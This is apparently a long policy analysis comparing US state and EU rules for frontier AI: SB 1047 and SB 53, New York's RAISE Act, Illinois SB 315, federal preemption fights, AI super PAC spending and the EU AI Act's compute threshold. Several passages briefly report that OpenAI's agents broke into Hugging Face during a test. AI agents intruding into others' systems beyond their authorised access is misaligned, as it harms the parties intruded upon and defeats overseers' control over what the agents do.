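SB 53 does not fix the problem Newsom identified. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore misses DeepSeek-V3, as SB 1047 would have, and also exempts a well-funded start-up with a huge model but no revenue from most of its requirements. Its main duties also do not depend on how people use a model. SB 53 does count the computation used for later fine-tuning, which closes one gap. But it is harder to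 update than SB 1047 would have been, because a state department can only recommend a new threshold and the legislature has to adopt it.

If size-based rules give false security, SB 53 gives at least as much as SB 1047 would have. The most charitable explanation is that Newsom came to see the threshold as a first filter, good enough for a duty to publish but not for a duty that could lead to a lawsuit. That view is reasonable and close to what defenders of compute thresholds had argued, but his veto message took a different one. The threshold was therefore probably not his decisive objection in 2024. Industry had fought hardest over liability, and SB 53 has none, which is more consistent with the influence of lobbying than with his stated reason. The panel's report also made it easier for Newsom to sign, since he could say that this time he was following the evidence.

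### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, in June 2025. That version barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York reached nearly the same result as California without a veto, because Hochul could get a weaker law by threatening one and California already had a law to copy.

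Illinois went a little further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It mostly follows the other two laws but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, and the company must publish a redacted report.

The Illinois AI regulation bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standards. SB 1047 would have addressed this problem by requiring a state agency to write rules for auditors, whereas Illinois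 relies on generally accepted standards and best practices that hardly exist yet for frontier AI.

OpenAI supported the Illinois bill even though it had opposed SB 1047, which also required annual audits. This suggests that audits were not the main obstacle. But OpenAI's situation had also changed. It told Illinois senators that three states with matching laws could create a "de facto national direction of travel". A company worried about 50 different state laws might well prefer that to waiting for Congress. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

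### The four texts compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP | Survived |
| Revenue test for main duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Added |
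| Liability for harm | Duty of reasonable care; state can seek damages | None added | None added | None added | Vanished |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Vanished |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | One or none (accounts differ) | Every year from 2028 | Came back |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Relaxed, then came back |
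| Maximum fines | 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Survived, but much smaller |

The New York thresholds come from Levi and colleagues, who consider Illinois the only state to require an independent audit. Dougherty reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply.

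The fines are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity or a whistleblower.

A bigger weakness is that the companies write their own frameworks. In Illinois, a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and California has a similar rule. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop development unilaterally in February 2026, California's law did not prevent this. Audits don't solve the problem either. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general argue in court that the plan itself was careless.

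### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress came close to blocking these laws before California had passed SB 53. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium in the Senate by tying it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican governors and child-safety groups had opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had abandoned a compromise with Cruz the day before because she wanted to protect her state's musicians from AI imitations. Many senators were therefore defending laws unrelated to frontier models.

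In December 2025, after another attempt in Congress failed, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did not stop Pritzker or Hochul, who signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

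Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that it would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law.

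The draft would have frozen state laws on AI development but, in exchange, required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). For those four companies, that is twice as often as Illinois requires, and the requirement would have applied nationally. House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups opposed it. A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

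### Campaign money

Some in the industry also tried to change who wrote the laws. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

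Bores was Leading the Future's main target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. The group said it supported regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators.

| Race in 2026 | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores; about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
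| California's 11th District, general election | Over $3 million for Wiener | Wiener beat Connie Chan |
| South Carolina Senate, general election | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York, but it is hard to say its money was responsible. Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who wanted stricter rules could have chosen either man. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used a slightly lower total and still found that this contest took $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries.

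Illinois legislators weren't deterred either, and passed SB 315 almost unanimously during the campaign. Pritzker signed the bill 13 days after Bores lost.

Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats across the whole cycle, and most of the Republicans that either side backed lost. A much-quoted figure of $250 million includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' groups lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November, but most of the $250 million came from crypto. Altman had admitted in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

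Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won the seat Pelosi is giving up. Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). The money supporting him came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that gets substantial funding from Anthropic, and his opponents criticised him for it. Wiener replied that the group supported him because of his record on AI regulation.

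Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) reports that Wiener wants a strong federal regulator, opposes broad preemption of state laws and thinks AI development should slow down. He also wants federal law to require audits and a kill switch. California, New York and Illinois left the kill switch out of their laws, so if that requirement returns, it will probably be in Congress.

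## The compute threshold that survived in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is lower than the American thresholds. It has stayed in place since negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, although it met the same technical criticism as the American thresholds and three of the EU's largest governments had tried to prevent any binding rules for the models it covers.

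The threshold probably survived because it applied to very few companies, none of them European at first, and because the duties it triggers had already begun when the EU delayed other parts of the Act. Its practical effect is hard to judge, since the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026 and its known enforcement since then has consisted of requests for information.

### What the threshold does

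If a developer uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. It then counts as a model with systemic risk, meaning roughly that it could do serious harm across the EU. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also:

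- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack

None of this requires approval before release, so it is not licensing.

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes clear that the model will. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that because companies plan their training runs, they may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

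A developer can rebut the presumption by proving that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. Meta would have struggled to prove this for Llama 3.1 405B, which used almost four times the threshold. A company whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and did badly on most tests would have a better chance.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, based on criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users. It could designate an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 this way. The developer would have to wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and would need new reasons.

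The Commission can also change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. In California, by contrast, a state department can only recommend a new threshold to the legislature. On paper, the EU can therefore address Governor Newsom's complaint that size-based rules miss dangerous small models, and critics' objection that any fixed number goes out of date.

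### The dispute of late 2023

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations. By autumn 2023 they were discussing a tiered system with the strictest duties for the most powerful "foundation models", an older term for roughly the same models.

On 10 November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for any foundation model, and Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting. About a week later the three governments circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish basic information about their models and face no penalties at first. The governments wanted the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, much as IBM had argued in the US Senate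 that May.

Two start-ups had much to gain from this. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, was France's best hope of competing with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products rather than models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and campaigned against strict rules. Both men sat on an AI committee the French government set up in September. Germany's equivalent was Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg, which announced a funding round of more than $500 million that November from backers including Bosch and SAP. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, also opposed regulating foundation models, and journalists in Brussels attributed much of the German position to the company's lobbying.

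The companies had access, and the governments' paper closely matched what the companies wanted. But both governments already wanted a national AI champion and might have taken the same position without much persuasion. Italy, which had no comparable company to protect, also signed the paper.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. Parliament got binding duties for the most powerful models. The three governments got light duties for all the others, some exemptions for open models, and codes of practice that companies could use to show they were complying.

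The threshold made this compromise much easier. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold, so the strict tier covered OpenAI. Neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha had a model close to the threshold. Mistral's first model, released that September, had 7.3 billion parameters. By the usual formula, it would have needed about 230 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, roughly 15 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B later used. The Commission acknowledged in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that only "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk, and put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros.

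President Emmanuel Macron complained three days after the deal that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. But France and the other governments approved the text unanimously in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative to American technology.

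Lobbying changed who had to comply with the rules and how, but it did not defeat them. If negotiators had insisted on strict duties for every foundation model, as some in Parliament wanted, France and Germany would have had more reason to keep resisting.

### The code of practice and the start of the duties

The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties.

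OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after opposing binding rules for models like theirs. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that there would be no pause and no grace period.

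The duties for general-purpose AI models began on schedule on 2 August 2025. But the Act had included a grace period of sorts from the start. The Commission could not enforce the duties for another year, and developers had until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission gave the companies half of what they had asked for by proposing the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act and part of its wider drive to cut red tape. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force three days later.

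The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for uses the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The text does not amend the threshold, the duties of general-purpose model developers, the dates those duties began, or the Commission's powers to investigate and fine these developers. It also keeps the power to change the threshold by delegated act. The changes nearest to these rules are small. The Commission can no longer make a code of practice generally valid across the EU, and it must publish its assessment of whether the codes are adequate.

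The Omnibus strengthens supervision of the same companies in one respect. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. It can inspect business premises in the EU for those systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

### Why the EU delayed one part and not the other

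| | High-risk systems | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Banks, employers, hospitals, manufacturers and their suppliers | A small number of model developers |
| Technical guidance | Standards were late | A code of practice since July 2025 |
| Who enforces the rules | Mostly national authorities, many of them late | The AI Office |
| Position in November 2025 | Duties had not begun | Duties had applied for three months |
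| After the Omnibus | December 2027 and August 2028 | No change |

The official reason for the delay is that companies were not getting the help they needed to comply. European standards bodies were supposed to write technical standards for high-risk systems, so that a company following them could assume it met the law. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. These problems were real, although legislators also have an incentive to blame practical problems rather than admit that they gave in to industry. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight member states had told the Commission about their contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, though the deadline was the previous August.

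Neither problem affected the general-purpose rules, because developers had the code and dealt with a single regulator in Brussels. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) could leave these rules alone without anyone facing a new deadline. To postpone them, the EU would have had to suspend duties already in force.

The number of companies affected also matters. High-risk rules reach almost every industry and every member state, so many companies had reason to want a delay. Banks, for example, welcomed it (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The largest model developers had much less to gain. Most had signed the code and presumably done much of the work, so a delay would mainly have helped competitors who had not.

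Lobbying alone is a poor explanation of the difference, because the July 2025 letter asked for both delays and the companies got only one. American pressure is an even worse one, because the Trump administration had attacked European tech rules, yet the EU kept the part of the Act that applies mainly to American companies. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents cannot be the reason either, because it happened in July 2026, after both votes.

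Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only give the EU more time. She thinks the high-risk rules themselves demand too much. If she is right, companies will make much the same complaints as the new deadline approaches.

### A number chosen in 2023

The threshold has stayed at 10^25 while many more models have passed it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted more than 30 by June 2025, up from one or two when negotiators chose the threshold. Later counts are less reliable. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) cites Epoch for a count of more than 30, but the same blog's *EU AI Act Annex III Delay Confirmed* cites Epoch for a count of 12, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 count. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*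 reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

France and Germany have wanted to raise the threshold since at least 2025, to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising it. The Commission was due to brief governments on its plans in September 2025. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later it had not committed to a change, and the official text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

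The Commission's power to change the compute threshold by delegated act may have helped protect the clause. A government that disliked 10^25 could press the Commission to change it without asking legislators to reopen the general-purpose chapter, and the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification plans.

The Commission has not used its power to change the threshold, though, so the rule has not been kept up to date. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will have fewer ordinary models to supervise but will miss more of the efficient ones. It could make up for this by designating dangerous models individually, but the internal note listed work on the systemic-risk criteria, which would guide such decisions, among the tasks to set aside. Ansari points out that the EU's threshold also ignores computation that developers use after training, and neither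 change would fix this.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore have to pay up to €600 million, whereas the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million.

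The unit that evaluates models is small for its job. It has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, or about one per model if Epoch's count of more than 30 models is right. The Omnibus promises the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

Until August the AI Office had mostly held technical discussions with companies, and it planned to continue them and use formal powers where they fell short, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Mätzler, whose firm represents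 model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. The firm had found the regulator very cooperative before the requests.

On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests about that summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, the AI Office had found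 the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

The threshold has thus given the Commission a list of companies to question and a legal basis for questioning them. There is much less evidence that it has made models safer. OpenAI had been under the extra duties for almost a year when its agents broke into Hugging Face, although the Commission could not yet enforce them. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of both the pace and the resourcing of enforcement. (The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.)

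Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins. One likely difficulty is its definition of a general-purpose model. As quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are put on the market, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. The Commission could reply that its guidelines sometimes require notification before training is finished, so the Act must apply to some unreleased models. If the companies win that argument, the EU's threshold will identify the right developers, but the EU will have little power over what their models do before release.

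## How well each explanation fits the cases

Expert backlash and lobbying each explain the end of one proposal well. Framing shifts partly explain several of the endings, and capability surprises did more to revive proposals than to end them. A change of government explains the end of the federal rules better than any of these four factors does.

The ratings below rest on three questions:

- Did the supposed cause come before the decision?
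- Was it absent, or clearly weaker, where the same idea or a close relative survived?
- Did decision-makers cite it, or change their text to match it?

An explanation is strong if it has three yeses, partial if it has two, and weak if it has fewer. The ratings cover how a proposal ended, not why it came back. The EU's threshold has not ended, so its row shows which pressures were present.

| Proposal | Endorsement | How it ended | Returned? | Expert backlash | Lobbying | Framing shift | Capability surprise |
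|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic personhood | Non-binding resolution, 2017 | Commission left it out; Parliament reversed itself in 2020 | Only among scholars | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| AI Liability Directive | Commission proposal, 2022 | Commission withdrew it, 2025 | No | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Pause | Companies' conditional promises, from 2023 | Anthropic diluted its promise, 2026 | Yes, 2026 | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
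| Licensing | Company testimony and two senators' outline, 2023 | Later texts omitted it, 2024 and 2025 | In part, 2026 | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Federal compute thresholds | Executive order, 2023; export rule, 2025 | New administration dropped both, 2025 | Only in a bill | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| State compute threshold (SB 1047) | Bill passed by the legislature, 2024 | Governor vetoed it, 2024 | Yes, 2025, without liability | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak |
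| EU compute threshold | Law in force | Has not ended | Not applicable | Present | Present | Present | Present |

Several of these ratings could reasonably be one step higher or lower. Lobbying's "partial" rating, for instance, averages a good fit with the federal export rule and almost no fit with the executive order.

### Expert criticism

Electronic personhood is the best evidence for expert influence. The Commission's advisers rejected the idea a year before Parliament did, and Parliament's reasoning closely followed theirs. Parliament's request for liability rules, which the same advisers supported in principle, went ahead. But personhood was also the easiest proposal to defeat, because nobody with the power to make it law had adopted it.

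Experts did much less to decide what happened to compute thresholds. Critics made the same technical objections in Washington, California and Brussels, and got three different results:

| | Washington | California | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the threshold triggered | Reports to the government; export licences | In 2024, a duty of care that the state could enforce in court; in 2025, published safety plans | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
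| Legal form | Executive order and agency rule | Bill, then statute | Statute |
| Who could end it alone | The president or his officials | The governor, but only before signing | Nobody, though the Commission can propose a new number |
| Result | Ended | Vetoed, then adopted with lighter duties | Kept |

Some proposals survived even though the criticism had not eased. In July 2025, the policy writer Leicht argued in *A Moving Target* that the AI Act's drafters had repeatedly designed rules around the current technical approach, only for the field to move on. He thought SB 1047's threshold would already have been unreliable for identifying the most capable models. California adopted the same threshold less than three months later.

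If a flawed measure were enough to get a rule abandoned, all three thresholds should have been abandoned. California is the clearest comparison because the same governor rejected the 10^26 FLOP threshold and then accepted it with lighter duties. Expert backlash is still rated "partial" for California because his veto message used the critics' argument about small models.

### How much lobbying there is

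Washington has far more AI lobbyists than it did before ChatGPT. Tanglis and O'Grady's *Generative Influence* (2026) searched federal lobbying disclosures from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. It counted 1,332 lobbyists in 2022 and 3,570 in 2025, when they made up 26% of all federal lobbyists. The number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of lobbyist-client pairings in 2025.

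These figures overstate how many people work mainly on AI. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts in full, and the biggest employers on the list include Netflix and the American Hospital Association. The count also depends on the definitions used. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up more than 190% in a year. That implies fewer than 160 in 2022, about half of Tanglis and O'Grady's figure.

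Lobbying spending is also hard to interpret, because the totals don't separate companies that supported a rule from those that opposed it. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing opposing bills in Illinois in spring 2026. The bill OpenAI backed would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage.

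These totals don't prove that lobbying gets proposals abandoned. AI lobbying was flat until 2022 and jumped in 2023, when legislators began writing rules. Companies lobby because regulation is coming, so heavy lobbying and ambitious proposals will appear together whether or not the lobbying works.

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the tech industry's annual budget for lobbying in Brussels at €151 million (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). That was more than 50% higher than four years earlier. AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, and the largest companies averaged three meetings a day with EU officials and legislators (MLex, *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high*, 2025).

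Business gets most of the access. The Good Lobby (2026), summarising a report by Corporate Europe Observatory on the push to cut red tape, gives business groups 84% of the 2025 meetings of the 13 commissioners involved. Civil society organisations had 7.8%. For AI in particular, industry had 77% of the registered meetings that senior Commission figures held in 2023, according to an interviewee in Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

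The two percentages cover different sets of meetings, but both show a large advantage for industry. In 2023 the EU agreed to binding rules for the largest models despite that advantage, and in 2025 the Commission gave up on the liability directive. Unequal access alone therefore can't explain why the rules survived and the directive didn't.

The records also have gaps. Freund (2026), a German Green in the European Parliament, points out that companies don't legally have to join the EU's Transparency Register and that the data depends on what they choose to disclose. According to Transparency International EU (2026), legislators log meetings with the same organisation under different names, so researchers can't reliably match those meetings to the register. LobbyControl's *Big business spends more on lobbying than ever* (2026) gives a tech lobbying budget of €73 million that covers only the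 biggest spenders, so it is easy to misread as a steep fall from €151 million.

### Whether lobbying works

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 sets of experts in January and February 2024, mostly Americans from Congress, universities and think tanks. They defined regulatory capture as industry influence that produces policy against the public interest. As channels of industry influence, interviewees most often named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider (15 interviews), and direct advocacy (13). Most did not think companies had already captured US policy.

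The people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about weak regulation or none at all. The popular charge against Altman's licensing proposal, that companies use rules to hold back competitors, came up in only three interviews. One economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. The sample is small, though, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews also took place before any of the American cases in the table ended.

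Public comments on proposed rules provide evidence about lobbying that doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and used language models to extract the evidence each one cited. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This doesn't fit the explanation that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, since business comments should then have contained the most.

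This is a limited defence of the process. Tran and colleagues measured what sources commenters cited, but not whether agencies changed a rule because of those sources. A company that can get a private meeting may also not need to cite sources in its public comments.

A much larger study of EU lawmaking found that business often loses. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, compared the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other groups on 112 disputed issues with what the EU decided. The issues came from 70 proposals the Commission made between 2008 and 2010. Outcomes tended to move towards what citizen groups wanted and away from what business wanted, because most proposals added regulation and most became law. Business did better when few groups were fighting over an issue, or when Parliament had a smaller role.

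That pattern fits the two EU cases reasonably well. The fight over the AI Act was very public, and industry got a narrower rule but not the voluntary one it preferred. The liability directive attracted far less attention. However, Dür and colleagues measured whether groups got what they wanted, not whether their lobbying was the reason. They also began measuring only after the Commission had made a proposal, so they would have missed any idea that companies kept off the agenda.

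More direct evidence has to connect a company's demand to a change in the text. Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 provide that evidence, and industry resisted SB 53 much less once liability was gone. In a piece carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the EU's Digital Omnibus proposals with the industry's lobbying positions, article by article, and claimed to find signs of Big Tech's influence. But the Omnibus did not change the compute threshold, so even a convincing match elsewhere in the text would not show that the industry could get whatever it wanted.

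### Framing shifts

Decision-makers talked about competitiveness before abandoning several of the proposals, and often used it to justify the decision. But European officials also embraced "simplification" without changing the compute threshold, and Trump was still describing AI as a race in 2026 when his officials began reviewing models. A change in how officials talk seems to make it easier to drop a rule that somebody already wants removed.

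Framing is also hard to separate from lobbying. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, looked for signs of industry influence in 100 news stories about the AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. It found 249 instances, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Two of the dominant narratives were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

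News coverage is a rough measure of influence, because journalists are more likely to write about lobbying when there is a dispute to report. Companies may also repeat an argument without persuading anyone. One of the four events, the AI Act negotiations, ended in binding rules.

Some of the apparent shift in expert opinion may have the same source. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large companies, argues that tech firms fund organisations whose analysis supports the firms' positions, although those organisations may sincerely believe what they write. An official who hears complaints about red tape from a company, a think tank and a newspaper could easily take them for three independent opinions.

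### Capability surprises and the return of licensing

A surprise about what AI can do can weaken or strengthen the case for a rule. DeepSeek's cheap model made thresholds look obsolete, though no government changed one because of it. Anthropic's Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in made the lack of rules look reckless and helped to revive proposals for licensing and pauses.

Comparing how licensing was treated in different years helps separate the effects of the technology from those of politics. Altman proposed licensing in 2023 and rejected it in 2025, and officials improvised a version of it in 2026.

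Between 2023 and 2025, AI capability rose while support for licensing fell, so better models alone do not produce stricter rules. The people in charge hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so the surprise explains the revival much better than a change in leadership does.

Politicians can still disagree widely after the same shock. After the break-in, Senator Sanders wanted a halt, while the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Trump called the concern about AI a "hoax", Roll Call reported. In the same set of posts, he claimed that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The export controls on Anthropic's models made that claim hard to dispute, though it was an odd argument against guardrails.

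Surprises also tend to revive parts of a proposal rather than the whole. By September 2026, for example, SB 1047's shutdown requirement had reappeared in a House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require a "kill switch" for powerful frontier models.

### Changes of government, easy reversals and vetoes

An election is the best explanation for the end of Biden's executive order, and a good one for the export rule. New presidents cancel their predecessors' policies even when they keep some of the aims. Tran and colleagues mention a 2021 memorandum in which Biden told agencies to base decisions on the best available science. Trump withdrew it four years later and issued his own order on scientific standards. His officials similarly repealed the export rule but brought back some of its restrictions on chips.

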